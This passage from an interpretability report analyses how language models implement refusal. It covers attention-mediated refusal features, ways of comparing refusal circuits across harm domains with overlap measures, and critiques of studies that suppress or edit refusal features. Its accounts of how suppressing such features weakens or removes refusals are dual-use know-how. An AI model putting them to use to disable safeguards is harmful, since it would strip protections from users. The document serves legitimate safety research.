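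That left the possibility that refusal features interfere with those heads. The researchers labeled one such feature "refuse and redirect" because it is active in conversations where the assistant notices harm and offers an alternative. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention.

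The query-side refusal feature interacts with key-side "harm detection" features, which are active on harmful phrases, rather than acting directly on the "correct answer" feature. The researchers measured this interaction in one of the answer-selecting heads and compared it with 1,000 random pairs of features. It was negative and 3.4 standard deviations below the average, so a position where harm features are active gets a lower attention score. The correct answer to a dangerous question is likely to be at such a position, so the wrong answer can get a higher score.

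If this account is right, making the wrong option look harmful should help Claude choose the correct one. Adding the harm-detection feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but removing it from the correct option did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, and also found that unexplained errors interact with the refusal feature. The mechanism is therefore only partly understood, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

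A graph with frozen attention would miss most of this. It would show the heads carrying the wrong letter to the output, but not that a refusal feature had changed which positions they attended to. The refusal feature could have a small influence in the graph even though suppressing it corrects nearly all the answers.

The researchers found similar interactions when a user listed medical symptoms and when Claude responded to a request for a fake invoice by offering a legitimate template. They did not report steering experiments for these cases. Before chat training, the base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so the behavior emerged during later training.

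### Attention is more selective than MLPs

Much of the distinction between requests to refuse and requests to answer also seems to come from attention. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the output of individual attention and MLP layers aligned with the refusal direction at the last token. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 on both harmful and harmless prompts.

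The MLP layers generally pushed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention layers pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts but had little effect, or pushed the other way, on harmless ones. This difference was clearest in layer 13 of Phi-4-mini and layers 11 and 18 of Qwen3-4B. Siu and colleagues suggest that MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal, and that attention adjusts it according to the request.

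Attention could distinguish harmful requests in the middle layers and still oppose refusal near the output, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from Sarvam-30B, where the experts produced the refusal and attention opposed it. Kompella and Mahajan found that opposition in the last layer, whereas Siu and colleagues studied only the layers that build up the refusal direction by the middle of the network.

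In a graph of a single refusal, MLP features that promote refusal on every prompt could have a high influence on "I" without explaining why the model refused this request. Tracing the matching harmless prompt would expose these features, because they should appear in both graphs. The same check matters when comparing harm domains, since weapons and fraud refusals would share these features even if the model detected the two kinds of harm separately.

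How much an attribution graph misses by freezing attention depends on why the attention layers are selective. A head might attend to the same word in both prompts, with a harm feature present at that word only in the harmful prompt. An ordinary attribution graph would show this, because the harm feature would have an edge through the head. Alternatively, the head might attend to different words in the two prompts, and the graph would not explain that change. Siu and colleagues measured only the attention layers' outputs, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

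To test whether refusal depends more on where attention heads attend or on the information they carry, a researcher could run a harmless prompt with the attention patterns recorded from a harmful prompt of the same length. If the refusal signal rises, part of the decision depends on where the heads attend. If it stays low, the information they carry is probably more important.

### Whether circuit-tracer can trace attention

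Kamath and colleagues invited others to add attention to the open-source circuit-tracer library in July 2025, but the library does not appear to include it as of October 2026. The PyPI page for the third-party fork, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists only features, error nodes, input tokens and output logits as parts of the graph.

The closest public alternative comes from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, which released its tools for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that the tools replace attention layers with sparse features, called low-rank sparse attention (LORSA), and MLPs with transcoders. Anyone can generate these graphs on Neuronpedia, where attention features appear as triangles. According to Neuronpedia, the release also includes query-key tracing. Its announcement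 lists a separate update to circuit-tracer, which concerned transcoders rather than attention.

For now, a practical approach is to trace a refusal with circuit-tracer, then trace the same prompt in Qwen3-1.7B with attention nodes included, if that model also refuses it. The second graph can suggest which features direct attention to the harmful words. Models differ in what their refusals depend on, so an explanation found in Qwen would still need testing in the original model, with an intervention that lets attention patterns change.

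## Comparing refusal graphs across harm domains

Lindsey and colleagues show a group labeled "harmful requests" in their graphs for both the bleach and bomb requests, but they don't report whether the two groups contain the same features. To find out whether refusals share a circuit across harm domains, a researcher needs many graphs from each domain, all built the same way, and a measure of their overlap.

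As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of refusal graphs across harm domains using circuit-tracer. Goel and colleagues counted transcoder features that recurred between responses, but all their prompts were about suicidal thoughts. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared refusal circuits for five categories of harm, but its circuits consisted of MLP output channels instead of transcoder features. A comparison by harm domain could count recurring transcoder features, as Goel and colleagues did, across the harm categories in *C-ΔΘ*.

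### What each answer predicts

The three possible answers predict different overlaps between domains at different depths in the model:

| Answer | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared circuit | High | High | High |
| Converging circuits | Low | Rising | High |
| Separate circuits | Low | Low | Low until just before the output |

Overlap between domains is high or low only relative to the overlap within one domain. Two weapons requests contain different words, so their graphs will differ in the first few layers even if the model processes them identically from then on. If the domains share a circuit, the graphs for a weapons request and a fraud request should overlap about as much as those for two weapons requests, at every depth. If separate circuits converge, the overlap between domains should be lower than the overlap within one in the early layers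 and match it later. If the circuits stay separate, it should remain lower until the last few layers, where all the graphs contain features that promote "I".

The overlap between refusal graphs could also differ between pairs of domains. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that several harm categories shared features for concepts such as violence and legal terminology, in addition to a set of features common to all categories. A feature for illegality might appear in the graphs for fraud and cybercrime but not in those for self-harm. It is therefore better to report the overlap for each pair than a single average.

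A feature's position in the prompt, as well as its layer, affects how far upstream it is. A feature in layer 20 could be active on the word "bomb" or on the template token just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template, so it makes sense to compare harm domains separately in these two parts of the prompt. Features shared across domains within the request would be stronger evidence of a common way of recognizing harm than features shared within the template.

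### Choosing the requests

A labeled benchmark such as *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a good source of requests. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, including fraud, self-harm and system intrusion. Equal numbers matter because averaging over more graphs reduces noise, which can increase the average's overlap with other averages. In the ten earlier datasets that Xie and colleagues examined, fraud requests were more than three times as common as self-harm requests.

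All 440 requests are instructions, such as "Write a tutorial", rather than questions. This removes one difference between domains, but others remain. If most fraud requests ask for emails and most cybercrime requests ask for code, a feature for emails will look like part of a fraud circuit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in tracing how Gemma 2 2B represents several concepts. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none of the graphs for simple recall. It responded to comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual", so it reflected how the questions were worded. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking for the same kinds of text in every domain.

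Each harmful request also needs to be paired with a harmless one on the same subject. Kasliwal and colleagues used pairs that shared a topic and style but called for different outcomes. For example, a researcher could pair a request for a phishing email with a request for an email warning customers about phishing. Such pairs help separate features for the subject from features for a harmful request.

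Ten requests per category may not be enough, because the comparison can only use requests that the model refuses. The six unmodified models that Kasliwal and colleagues tested refused between 1.0% and 64.6% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and category. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* kept only seven of the eleven categories in its dataset, because the models refused too few requests in the others. The researcher will probably have to write more requests for some domains.

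For this filter, the researcher should keep only requests where the full reply is a refusal and begins with the chosen token. The benchmark's definition of a refusal isn't enough, because Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it begins "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this".

This filter can introduce its own bias. A model might open most self-harm refusals with sympathy and most fraud refusals with "I cannot". If the researcher keeps only refusals that begin with "I cannot", the remaining self-harm requests will be unusual. The researcher can reveal this bias by reporting how many requests the filter removed from each domain, and can check whether it changes the comparison by tracing some of the removed requests from their own opening words.

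All the prompts need the same chat template and similar lengths. A prompt with 60 tokens has about three times as many active features as one with 20, so each feature is likely to have a smaller share of the influence. The longer prompt may also exceed circuit-tracer's limit of 7,500 feature nodes. After the main comparison, the researcher can repeat it with reworded requests. SORRY-Bench includes 20 variations of each request, such as questions, slang and misspellings.

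### Using one target for every graph

Every graph should target the same output at the same position. A suitable target is "I" minus "Here" at the last template token, if the model usually begins helpful answers with "Here". If the weapons graphs targeted "I" and the fraud graphs targeted "Sorry", some of the difference between them would come from the choice of words.

Palit and colleagues show how much the target can affect the result. They traced the same prompts once from the next token and once from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, the results were as follows:

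| Features removed | Mean toxicity score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the graph traced from the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the graph traced from the next token | 101.8 | 100% |

The graphs that explained the model's next token therefore omitted many of the features that helped it represent toxicity. A refusal graph traced from "I" could also omit part of how the model recognizes harm.

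The problem may be smaller for refusals, since recognizing harm has to affect the next token if the model is to refuse because of it. But the model could also represent harm in ways that don't contribute to refusing. Tracing a second set of graphs from a harmfulness direction, measured at the last token of the request, could help check for this. If the domains overlap in those graphs but not in the graphs traced from the token "I", the model may recognize harm in a similar way across domains but connect it to refusal separately in each one.

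### Turning graphs into shares of influence

Each feature is identified by its layer and its number in the transcoder. Feature 500 in layer 10 is the same feature in every graph from the same transcoder, regardless of which token activates it. The numbers don't correspond across transcoders, so every graph in the comparison has to use the same transcoder.

The researcher first divides the layers into bands, such as early, middle and late. Within each band, they add up a feature's influence on the target over all the token positions being compared, then divide by the total influence of all features in the band. Averaging over the requests in a domain gives the feature's share:

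$$p_D(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_i B_x(f,i)}{\sum_{g} \sum_i B_x(g,i)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of requests from one domain, $B_x(f,i)$ is the influence of feature $f$ at position $i$ in the graph for request $x$, and $g$ runs over all features in the band. Dividing within each graph first gives every request the same weight.

Adding up a feature's importance across positions favors features that are active on many tokens, such as those for the chat format. Goel and colleagues avoided this by using only each feature's highest importance at any single position. Trying both methods would show whether the result depends on these features.

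Graphs are best compared unpruned, or with the same number of features kept from each. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) pruned its circuit-tracer graphs to the features responsible for 80% of the effect on the output. That works well for reading individual graphs, but it can keep 50 features from one graph and 200 from another. Two sets of those sizes can share at most a quarter of their combined features, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Goel and colleagues instead took the 100 most important features from each response, partly because a fixed importance threshold left two responses with no features.

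Overall properties of the graphs, such as the number of nodes or how influence is distributed across layers, are easier to compare than individual features, but they may reveal little about a model's behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), a small study of paired graphs, found that most structural measures did not predict what the model did. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) similarly found that no single structural property of its graphs cleanly separated different kinds of model failure.

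### Two measures of overlap

Jaccard overlap is the number of features that two domains have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of features from domains $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

This treats a feature with 40% of the influence the same as one with 0.1%. Influence-weighted overlap takes the smaller of the two domains' shares for each feature and adds them up:

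$$W = \sum_f \min\big(p_A(f),\, p_B(f)\big)$$

Both measures range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Weighted overlap is 1 only when the domains use the same features and each feature has the same share of influence in both.

In an invented example, the graphs for a request for a dangerous chemical and a request for malware share only one feature in the early layers, a feature for requests in general.

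| Early feature | Chemical request | Malware request | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Request | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weighted overlap is 0.2. The Jaccard overlap is also 0.2, because one of the five features appears in both graphs. In the late layers, both requests use the same three features:

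| Late feature | Chemical request | Malware request | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Start of a reply | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weighted overlap is now 0.9 and the Jaccard overlap is 1.0. This is the pattern that converging circuits predict.

In real graphs, the two measures can disagree. Two domains might share one harmful-request feature that carries half the influence in each graph, but differ in hundreds of weak features. Their weighted overlap would be at least 0.5, while their Jaccard overlap would be close to zero. The reverse can happen when two domains share many weak features but differ in the few most influential ones. The weighted measure is more relevant to whether the domains share a mechanism, but Jaccard is useful for checking whether one or two strong features account for the result.

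### The ceiling: two halves of one domain

An overlap of 0.4 between the weapons and fraud graphs could be high or low, depending on how similar the graphs within each domain are. To find the highest overlap to expect, the researcher splits one domain's requests into two random halves and measures the overlap between their graphs. Repeating this with different splits shows how much this ceiling varies.

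The groups have to be the same size as those in the comparison between domains. If a domain has ten requests, each half has only five, and averages over five graphs are noisier than averages over ten. A ceiling computed from the halves would therefore be too low for a comparison between full domains, so that comparison should also use five requests from each domain.

The ceiling may be well below 1. Palit and colleagues found that the graphs for a single concept varied considerably from prompt to prompt, although the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. Goel and colleagues also found some repetition, with 109 features appearing among the most important in at least two of six responses from Gemma 2 2B. If refusals behave similarly, two individual graphs could have little in common, while averages over many graphs would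 show a stable set of important features.

### The floor: harmless requests

Some overlap between domains has nothing to do with harm. The researcher can estimate it by comparing the harmless twins from one domain with those from another. A prompt asking for an email that warns about phishing and one asking for an explanation of antivirus software are both user requests, use the same template and lead to a reply from the assistant. Their graphs will share features for all three.

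With the floor and the ceiling, the researcher can put the overlap between domains on a common scale:

$$R = \frac{W_{\text{between}} - W_{\text{floor}}}{W_{\text{ceiling}} - W_{\text{floor}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the harmful requests overlap no more than harmless ones, and 1 means that they overlap as much as requests from the same domain. The following values use the overlaps from the worked example, with invented floors and ceilings:

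| Layers | Between domains | Floor | Ceiling | Rescaled overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The score becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together, because a small error in either then has a large effect.

The harmless floor is also less suitable for late layers. Harmless twins lead to helpful answers, so their late features include some that promote the token "Here" and have nothing to do with declining. Refusals where the model doesn't know the answer, as in the Batkin example, are a better control for these layers.

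### Chance: shuffled labels

Even if the model treated two domains identically, the overlap between them would sometimes fall below the ceiling by chance. A researcher can estimate how often by shuffling the domain labels. With ten fraud requests and ten self-harm requests, they pool all 20, randomly divide them into two groups of ten, and measure the overlap between the groups. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the overlap is as low as it is between the real domains. If this almost never happens, the domains differ in some way. If the analysis pairs each harmful request with a harmless twin, the two should stay in the same group when shuffled.

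The difference may still be too small to matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found on inputs from the same group with circuits from different groups. For attention components, the Jaccard overlap within groups was only 0.014 to 0.042 higher than between groups, but the difference was statistically significant in every model tested. If refusals gave a similar result, the harm domains would be distinguishable, but their circuits would be much closer to one shared circuit than to separate ones.

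Shuffling tests only whether two domains differ. To test whether they overlap more than unrelated features would, the researcher can compare them with randomly chosen sets of features. If each random set contains a fraction $q$ of all the candidates, the Jaccard overlap between two sets will be about $q/(2-q)$. This is about 0.11 when each set contains 20% of the candidates, but only about 0.0005 when each contains 0.1%. Transcoder graphs use a tiny fraction of the available features, so almost any repetition will exceed this baseline, and the comparison with harmless requests is a much stricter test.

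### What can distort the overlap

**Chat features can inflate the overlap between graphs.** In the worked example, removing the feature for requests in general reduces the early overlap from 0.2 to zero. Removing the start-of-reply feature from the late layers and recalculating the shares reduces the overlap only from 0.9 to 0.875, so the late overlap depends little on that feature.

It is safer to remove only features that appear in harmless requests from every domain, and to report the overlap both with and without them. Removing every feature that also appears in the harmless twins would remove many harm-concept features, because the twins are about the same subjects as the harmful requests. The early layers might then seem to contain nothing specific to each domain.

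**Split features can reduce the overlap.** Suppose the transcoder has one harmful-request feature for chemicals and another for malware, even though the model treats both requests the same way. In the worked example, this split would lower the late overlap from 0.9 to 0.5. The Jaccard overlap would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, because only two of the four features would appear in both graphs.

The researcher can check the result by repeating the comparison with a smaller transcoder. They can also find pairs of features that read from and write to the model in nearly the same directions, and count each pair as one feature. If the overlap then rises sharply, the original result depended on how the transcoder divided the computation.

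**Error nodes can hide overlap.** Suppose error nodes account for 30% of the early influence in both domains, and the features in the worked example account for the other 70%. The known overlap is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the total. If the missing parts are computations the transcoder has no features for, they could be identical in both domains or completely different, so the full overlap could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.44. The researcher should report the share of influence from errors in every band, since a low overlap means little if much of the computation is missing.

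**The type of transcoder affects the pattern across layers.** Shortcuts in a cross-layer transcoder and repeated features in per-layer transcoders can both make converging circuits look separate for more layers than they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes these repeated features. A "malware" feature repeated over ten layers could keep the overlap low in all ten, even if the model has already combined malware with other harms into a general harmful-request signal. The result would be much more convincing if both types of transcoder agreed.

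### Finding out what the shared features represent

High overlap could come from features for harmful requests, but also from features for dangerous subjects or for instructions. Probe prompting helps tell these apart by testing each feature on several short texts that differ in a controlled way. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes an automated version in which a language model writes four or five such texts for each original prompt. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on where and how strongly it activates.

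In one of their examples, the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature seemed to respond to the word "is". In the additional texts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as" just before the word "capital", so they labeled it a feature for saying "capital". A feature in a refusal graph could be equally misleading if the researcher looked at only one request.

For refusals, the texts could vary the subject and whether the user asks for something harmful. The expected results for an idealized set of features would be:

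| Feature | Article about malware | Harmless coding request | Harmful malware request | Harmful chemical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Any request | Inactive | Active | Active | Active |
| Harmful malware request | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Any harmful request | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |

The two harmful prompts can't distinguish a general refusal feature from a general harmful-request feature, because the model refuses both prompts and either feature would give the same results. A harmless question that the model can't answer would separate them, since a general refusal feature should be active there and a harmful-request feature should not. A harmful request that the model answers would also help, because the harmful-request feature might be active without the refusal feature.

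This test would also reveal split features. If two harmful-request features have different numbers but respond to nearly the same texts, the researcher can treat them as one group. If one responds only to malware and the other only to chemicals, the model itself may represent the two subjects separately, or the transcoder may have split a general feature by subject. Activating each feature on the other domain's prompts and comparing their effects would help show which explanation is right.

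Birardi and Paulo tested their groups of features by trying to replace one fact with another in Gemma 2 2B, for example by suppressing the features for one US state and its capital and strengthening those for another. For state capitals, this produced the intended answer for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only by their influence. For painters' first names, the success rate was only 18.9%. These figures use the best of several combinations of features and strengths for each pair, so they overstate how well any single combination would work across all pairs.

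Birardi and Paulo tested only factual questions, and their rules would need adapting to refusals. For instance, they assign features partly by the single word that activates them most, while a harmful-request feature is likely to depend on a whole sentence.

### A causal test across domains

Overlap shows that the same features appear in two sets of graphs, but an intervention can test whether different harm concepts activate those features. The researcher activates upstream features from one domain on harmless prompts from another, then checks whether the downstream features from the second domain's refusals respond.

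For example, researchers could take the features for dangerous chemicals found in the refused chemical requests and activate them on a harmless request for code, at the same strengths as in the original refusals. They could then measure how strongly this activates the harmful-request features that were influential when the model refused to write malware. Because the harmless request mentions neither chemicals nor malware, any response in those harmful-request features should come from the added chemical features.

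| Circuits | Harmful-request features from the malware refusals | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | Increase | Increases |
| Separate | Little change | May increase through features specific to chemical requests |

Measuring refusal alone wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the added chemical features could cause a refusal in either case. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* doesn't resolve this, because it measured its features' effect on a single refusal direction but not on the features in between.

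The test should also be run in reverse, using malware features on harmless chemistry questions. If chemical features activate the downstream features seen in malware refusals, but malware features don't activate those seen in chemical refusals, the two circuits may share only part of their path.

A negative result would need careful interpretation because, as the bomb experiment in Claude showed, adding a dangerous subject without the intention to act on it may not be enough to cause a refusal. The harmless prompts should therefore ask the model to make or explain something, and the researcher should try the chemical features alone and with features for the user's intention.

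The controls need to match the features being tested. Birardi and Paulo chose as many random features in each layer as their labeled groups contained. In three of their four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did, although they rarely produced the intended replacement. A strong intervention can disrupt an answer without acting through the expected mechanism, so a loss of helpfulness in the refusal test would not by itself be evidence of a shared circuit.

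The strength of the intervention also matters. Birardi and Paulo first strengthened features by a factor of 20, but most of their successful interventions worked best at factors near 2.4 or 6.9. For a refusal, it is sensible to start from the activation found in the original request and increase it gradually.

Suppressing features on refused requests would test whether the model needs those features to refuse. If the circuits converge, suppressing the chemical features should weaken chemical refusals but leave malware refusals mostly intact, while suppressing the shared harmful-request features should weaken both. If suppressing the shared features affects only chemical refusals, then malware refusals either don't depend on them or can be produced by another path.

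## Measured overlap between refusals of different kinds

Four studies have used methods other than attribution graphs to measure how much refusals of different kinds have in common. Three appear earlier in this report. The fourth, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions.

| Study | Models | Kinds of refusal | What it compares |
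|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Seven categories of harm | SAE features |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Five categories of harm | MLP output channels |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B | Eleven, some unrelated to harm | Directions and SAE features |
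| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma 2 9B | Harmful requests, questions about the model itself | Directions and SAE features |

### Features that every harm category shares

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to comparing harm domains feature by feature. In every layer, the researchers picked the ten SAE features whose vectors aligned most closely with the refusal direction. For each harm category, they then estimated how much each one affected the model's choice of "I" as its first token, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

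Seven features appeared in the lists for all seven categories in Gemma, and ten did in Llama. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the researchers chose from 260 candidates. Two random lists of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 260 ≈ 1.5 features, while every pair of real lists shared at least seven. The Jaccard overlap between any two lists is therefore at least 7/33 ≈ 0.21 in Gemma and 10/30 ≈ 0.33 in Llama.

The choice of candidates favors shared features because every candidate had to lie close to a single refusal direction. A feature that contributes to fraud refusals from far upstream could easily point in another direction, and the method would then miss it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also define category-specific features broadly, as any feature missing from at least one category's list, so a feature shared by six of the seven categories still counts as specific.

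The researchers suppressed either the shared features or the category-specific ones while holding the other group at its original values. Suppressing the shared features weakened refusals in every category, and more than suppressing the category's own features did. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had little effect. The researchers concluded that the shared features produce the refusal and that the category-specific ones represent harmful subjects such as violence or drugs.

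*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also reports a shared core of features, but its numbers are harder to interpret. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, the researchers ranked 16,384 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. Four of the kinds are categories from SORRY-Bench: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. At layer 20, any two of these four lists shared between 951 and 963 features, compared with about 61 for random lists.

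That almost complete overlap may be inflated by features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The same four lists also shared 820 to 826 features with the list for unsupported requests, such as transcribing an audio file the model can't hear. Khindkar and Povarova used an SAE of the same size at the same layer and report an average of about 91 active features per token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many of these uninformative features. If the ranking breaks ties in the same order every time, they would appear in every list automatically.

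The paper also states that 893 features at this layer appear in all eleven lists. This conflicts with its table of pairs, in which two of the lists share only 767.

The features at the top of the lists are more informative. Some respond to many kinds of request, including one that a language model labeled "harmful content requests". Others have narrower labels, such as "criminal facilitation requests" and "targeted abuse generation", and resemble the features for dangerous weapon requests in Claude's bomb graph.

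But the labels depended on which prompts the language model writing them saw. Given prompts of every kind, it labeled one feature as responding to requests with missing inputs, but given only crime prompts, it labeled the same feature as responding to malware and doxxing requests. A feature shared by two domains does not necessarily represent a general idea of harm.

### Whether harm features drive the shared refusal features

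*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also tests whether different kinds of harm reach refusal through the shared features. The researchers suppressed the category-specific harm features and measured the shared ones on the template tokens just before the reply. As a control, they suppressed a random set of features 100 times as large.

| | Gemma, harm features | Gemma, random | Llama, harm features | Llama, random |
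|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in shared refusal features | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is the best evidence in the four studies that refusals converge. Features that differ between categories activate features that all the categories share, as the comparison of Claude's features had suggested. The control makes it unlikely that the size of the disturbance alone explains the effect.

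However, about half of the shared features' activity remained even when the researchers reversed the harm features' activations at three times their original strength, so other features must also contribute. The published figures are averages over the seven categories, so one category could depend much less on this route than the others. The SAEs were also trained on base models, so they may lack some of the features that respond to harmful requests.

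In Gemma, unlike in Llama, changes in the harm features were concentrated on the final template tokens, which suggests that these features can also influence the refusal directly. If so, part of the path may bypass the shared features, and the domains would converge less completely in Gemma than in Llama.

### Component masks in Llama 3.1 8B

Kasliwal and colleagues compared circuits made of MLP output channels. Each channel is one of the 4,096 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so a single channel carries parts of many features. The researchers scored 126,976 channels in 31 layers by importance to refusal and selected the top 20% for each category of harm, which gave masks of 25,395 channels each.

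| | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 0.606 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.562 |
| Hate | 0.606 | 1 | 0.546 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Health | 0.548 | 0.546 | 1 | 0.609 | 0.604 |
| Legal | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.609 | 1 | 0.566 |
| Sexual | 0.562 | 0.570 | 0.604 | 0.566 | 1 |

The values are Jaccard overlaps, and their mean across the ten pairs is 0.571. Kasliwal and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a largely shared subnetwork rather than five separate mechanisms.

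If two masks have the same size, a Jaccard overlap of $J$ means that they share a fraction $s$ of their channels:

$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{2 \times 0.571}{1.571} \approx 0.73$$

Any two categories therefore share about 73% of their selected channels, or roughly 18,500. Two random masks of this size would share only about 20%, which is a Jaccard overlap of about 0.11.

The comparison with 0.11 assumes the selected channels are spread evenly over the model, but they aren't. Kasliwal and colleagues found them mostly in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, with few in between. Those seven layers contain 28,672 channels, only slightly more than one mask contains. If every mask takes most of its channels from the same seven layers, any two masks will overlap a lot, even if the channels within each layer are chosen at random.

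The size of this effect depends on how concentrated the masks are. The following calculation uses assumed values and spreads the remaining channels evenly over the other 24 layers:

| Share of each mask in the seven layers | Channels shared by chance | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.56 |

At 90%, chance alone would produce nearly as much overlap as was measured. The masks may well overlap more than they would by chance, but showing this would require comparing them with random masks that have the same number of channels in each layer.

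The scoring method also limits what the masks can contain. It compares two runs of the model on the same harmful request, one followed by the opening of a refusal and the other by the opening of a helpful answer. Earlier tokens in a transformer can't depend on later ones, so the model's activity on the request is identical in both runs. A channel's score therefore reflects how it responds to the opening words of the reply, not to words in the request such as "bomb". The researchers drew those openings from the same two collections for every category.

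The overlap is therefore mostly evidence about the downstream part of refusal, where different kinds of refusal would share a lot whether they used a single circuit or separate circuits that converge. It provides little evidence about how the model recognizes different kinds of harm in the request.

Kasliwal and colleagues also give no estimate of the maximum overlap to expect, such as the overlap between two masks made from different crime requests, so 0.571 could be close to that maximum or well below it. The results come from one random seed, so the small differences between pairs might not appear again with another.

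### Strengthening refusals in one category

Kasliwal and colleagues also provide a partial test of whether strengthening refusals in one harm domain carries over to others, as a shared path predicts. For each category, they adjusted only the weights within its mask to make refusal more likely, then tested the edited model on several groups of SORRY-Bench requests. These are some of the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

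| Requests | Unedited model | Edited for crime | Edited for hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Hate | 76.2% | 95.0% | 86.2% |
| Health advice | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Legal and related advice | 65.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Sexual content | 67.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Editing the model for crime made it refuse more hate requests than editing it for hate did. The crime edit raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so the model hadn't begun to refuse everything.

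A shared final stage would be enough to explain this. The edit may have strengthened the step from a harmful-request signal to the refusal. Every domain that produces the signal would then benefit, even if the model recognizes each kind of harm separately. The health figures are also uncertain because that group appears to contain only ten requests.

A control experiment weakens the link between the transfer and the masks. The researchers repeated the edits on the least important channels. For Llama, this gave a refusal rate on the target category about 20 percentage points lower on average than editing the most important channels did, though the rate still rose above the unedited model's in all five categories. For Gemma 3 4B, the average difference between the two edits was less than four points, and editing the least important channels worked better on health. Edits outside the measured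 circuit can evidently strengthen refusal, so transfer between two categories doesn't require their masks to overlap.

### Eleven refusal directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions instead of components. To find the direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline. The activations came from a template token immediately before the reply.

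Some of the eleven kinds of refusal have nothing to do with harm, such as refusals of incomplete requests, questions nobody can answer, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as human. The main finding, that the directions differ considerably, is partly about how these refusals differ from refusals of harmful requests.

The results for Gemma 2 9B show a clear difference between the two groups:

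| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one harm category | 0.98 to 0.99 | 8° to 12° |
| Two different harm categories | 0.73 to 0.92 | 24° to 43° |
| A harm category and a kind unrelated to harm | 0.33 to 0.67 | 48° to 71° |

The harm categories are the four from SORRY-Bench. Their directions differ from one another by more than sampling noise, but much less than they differ from the directions for other refusals. Hate speech and crime were the most similar pair, and inappropriate topics and unqualified advice were the least similar.

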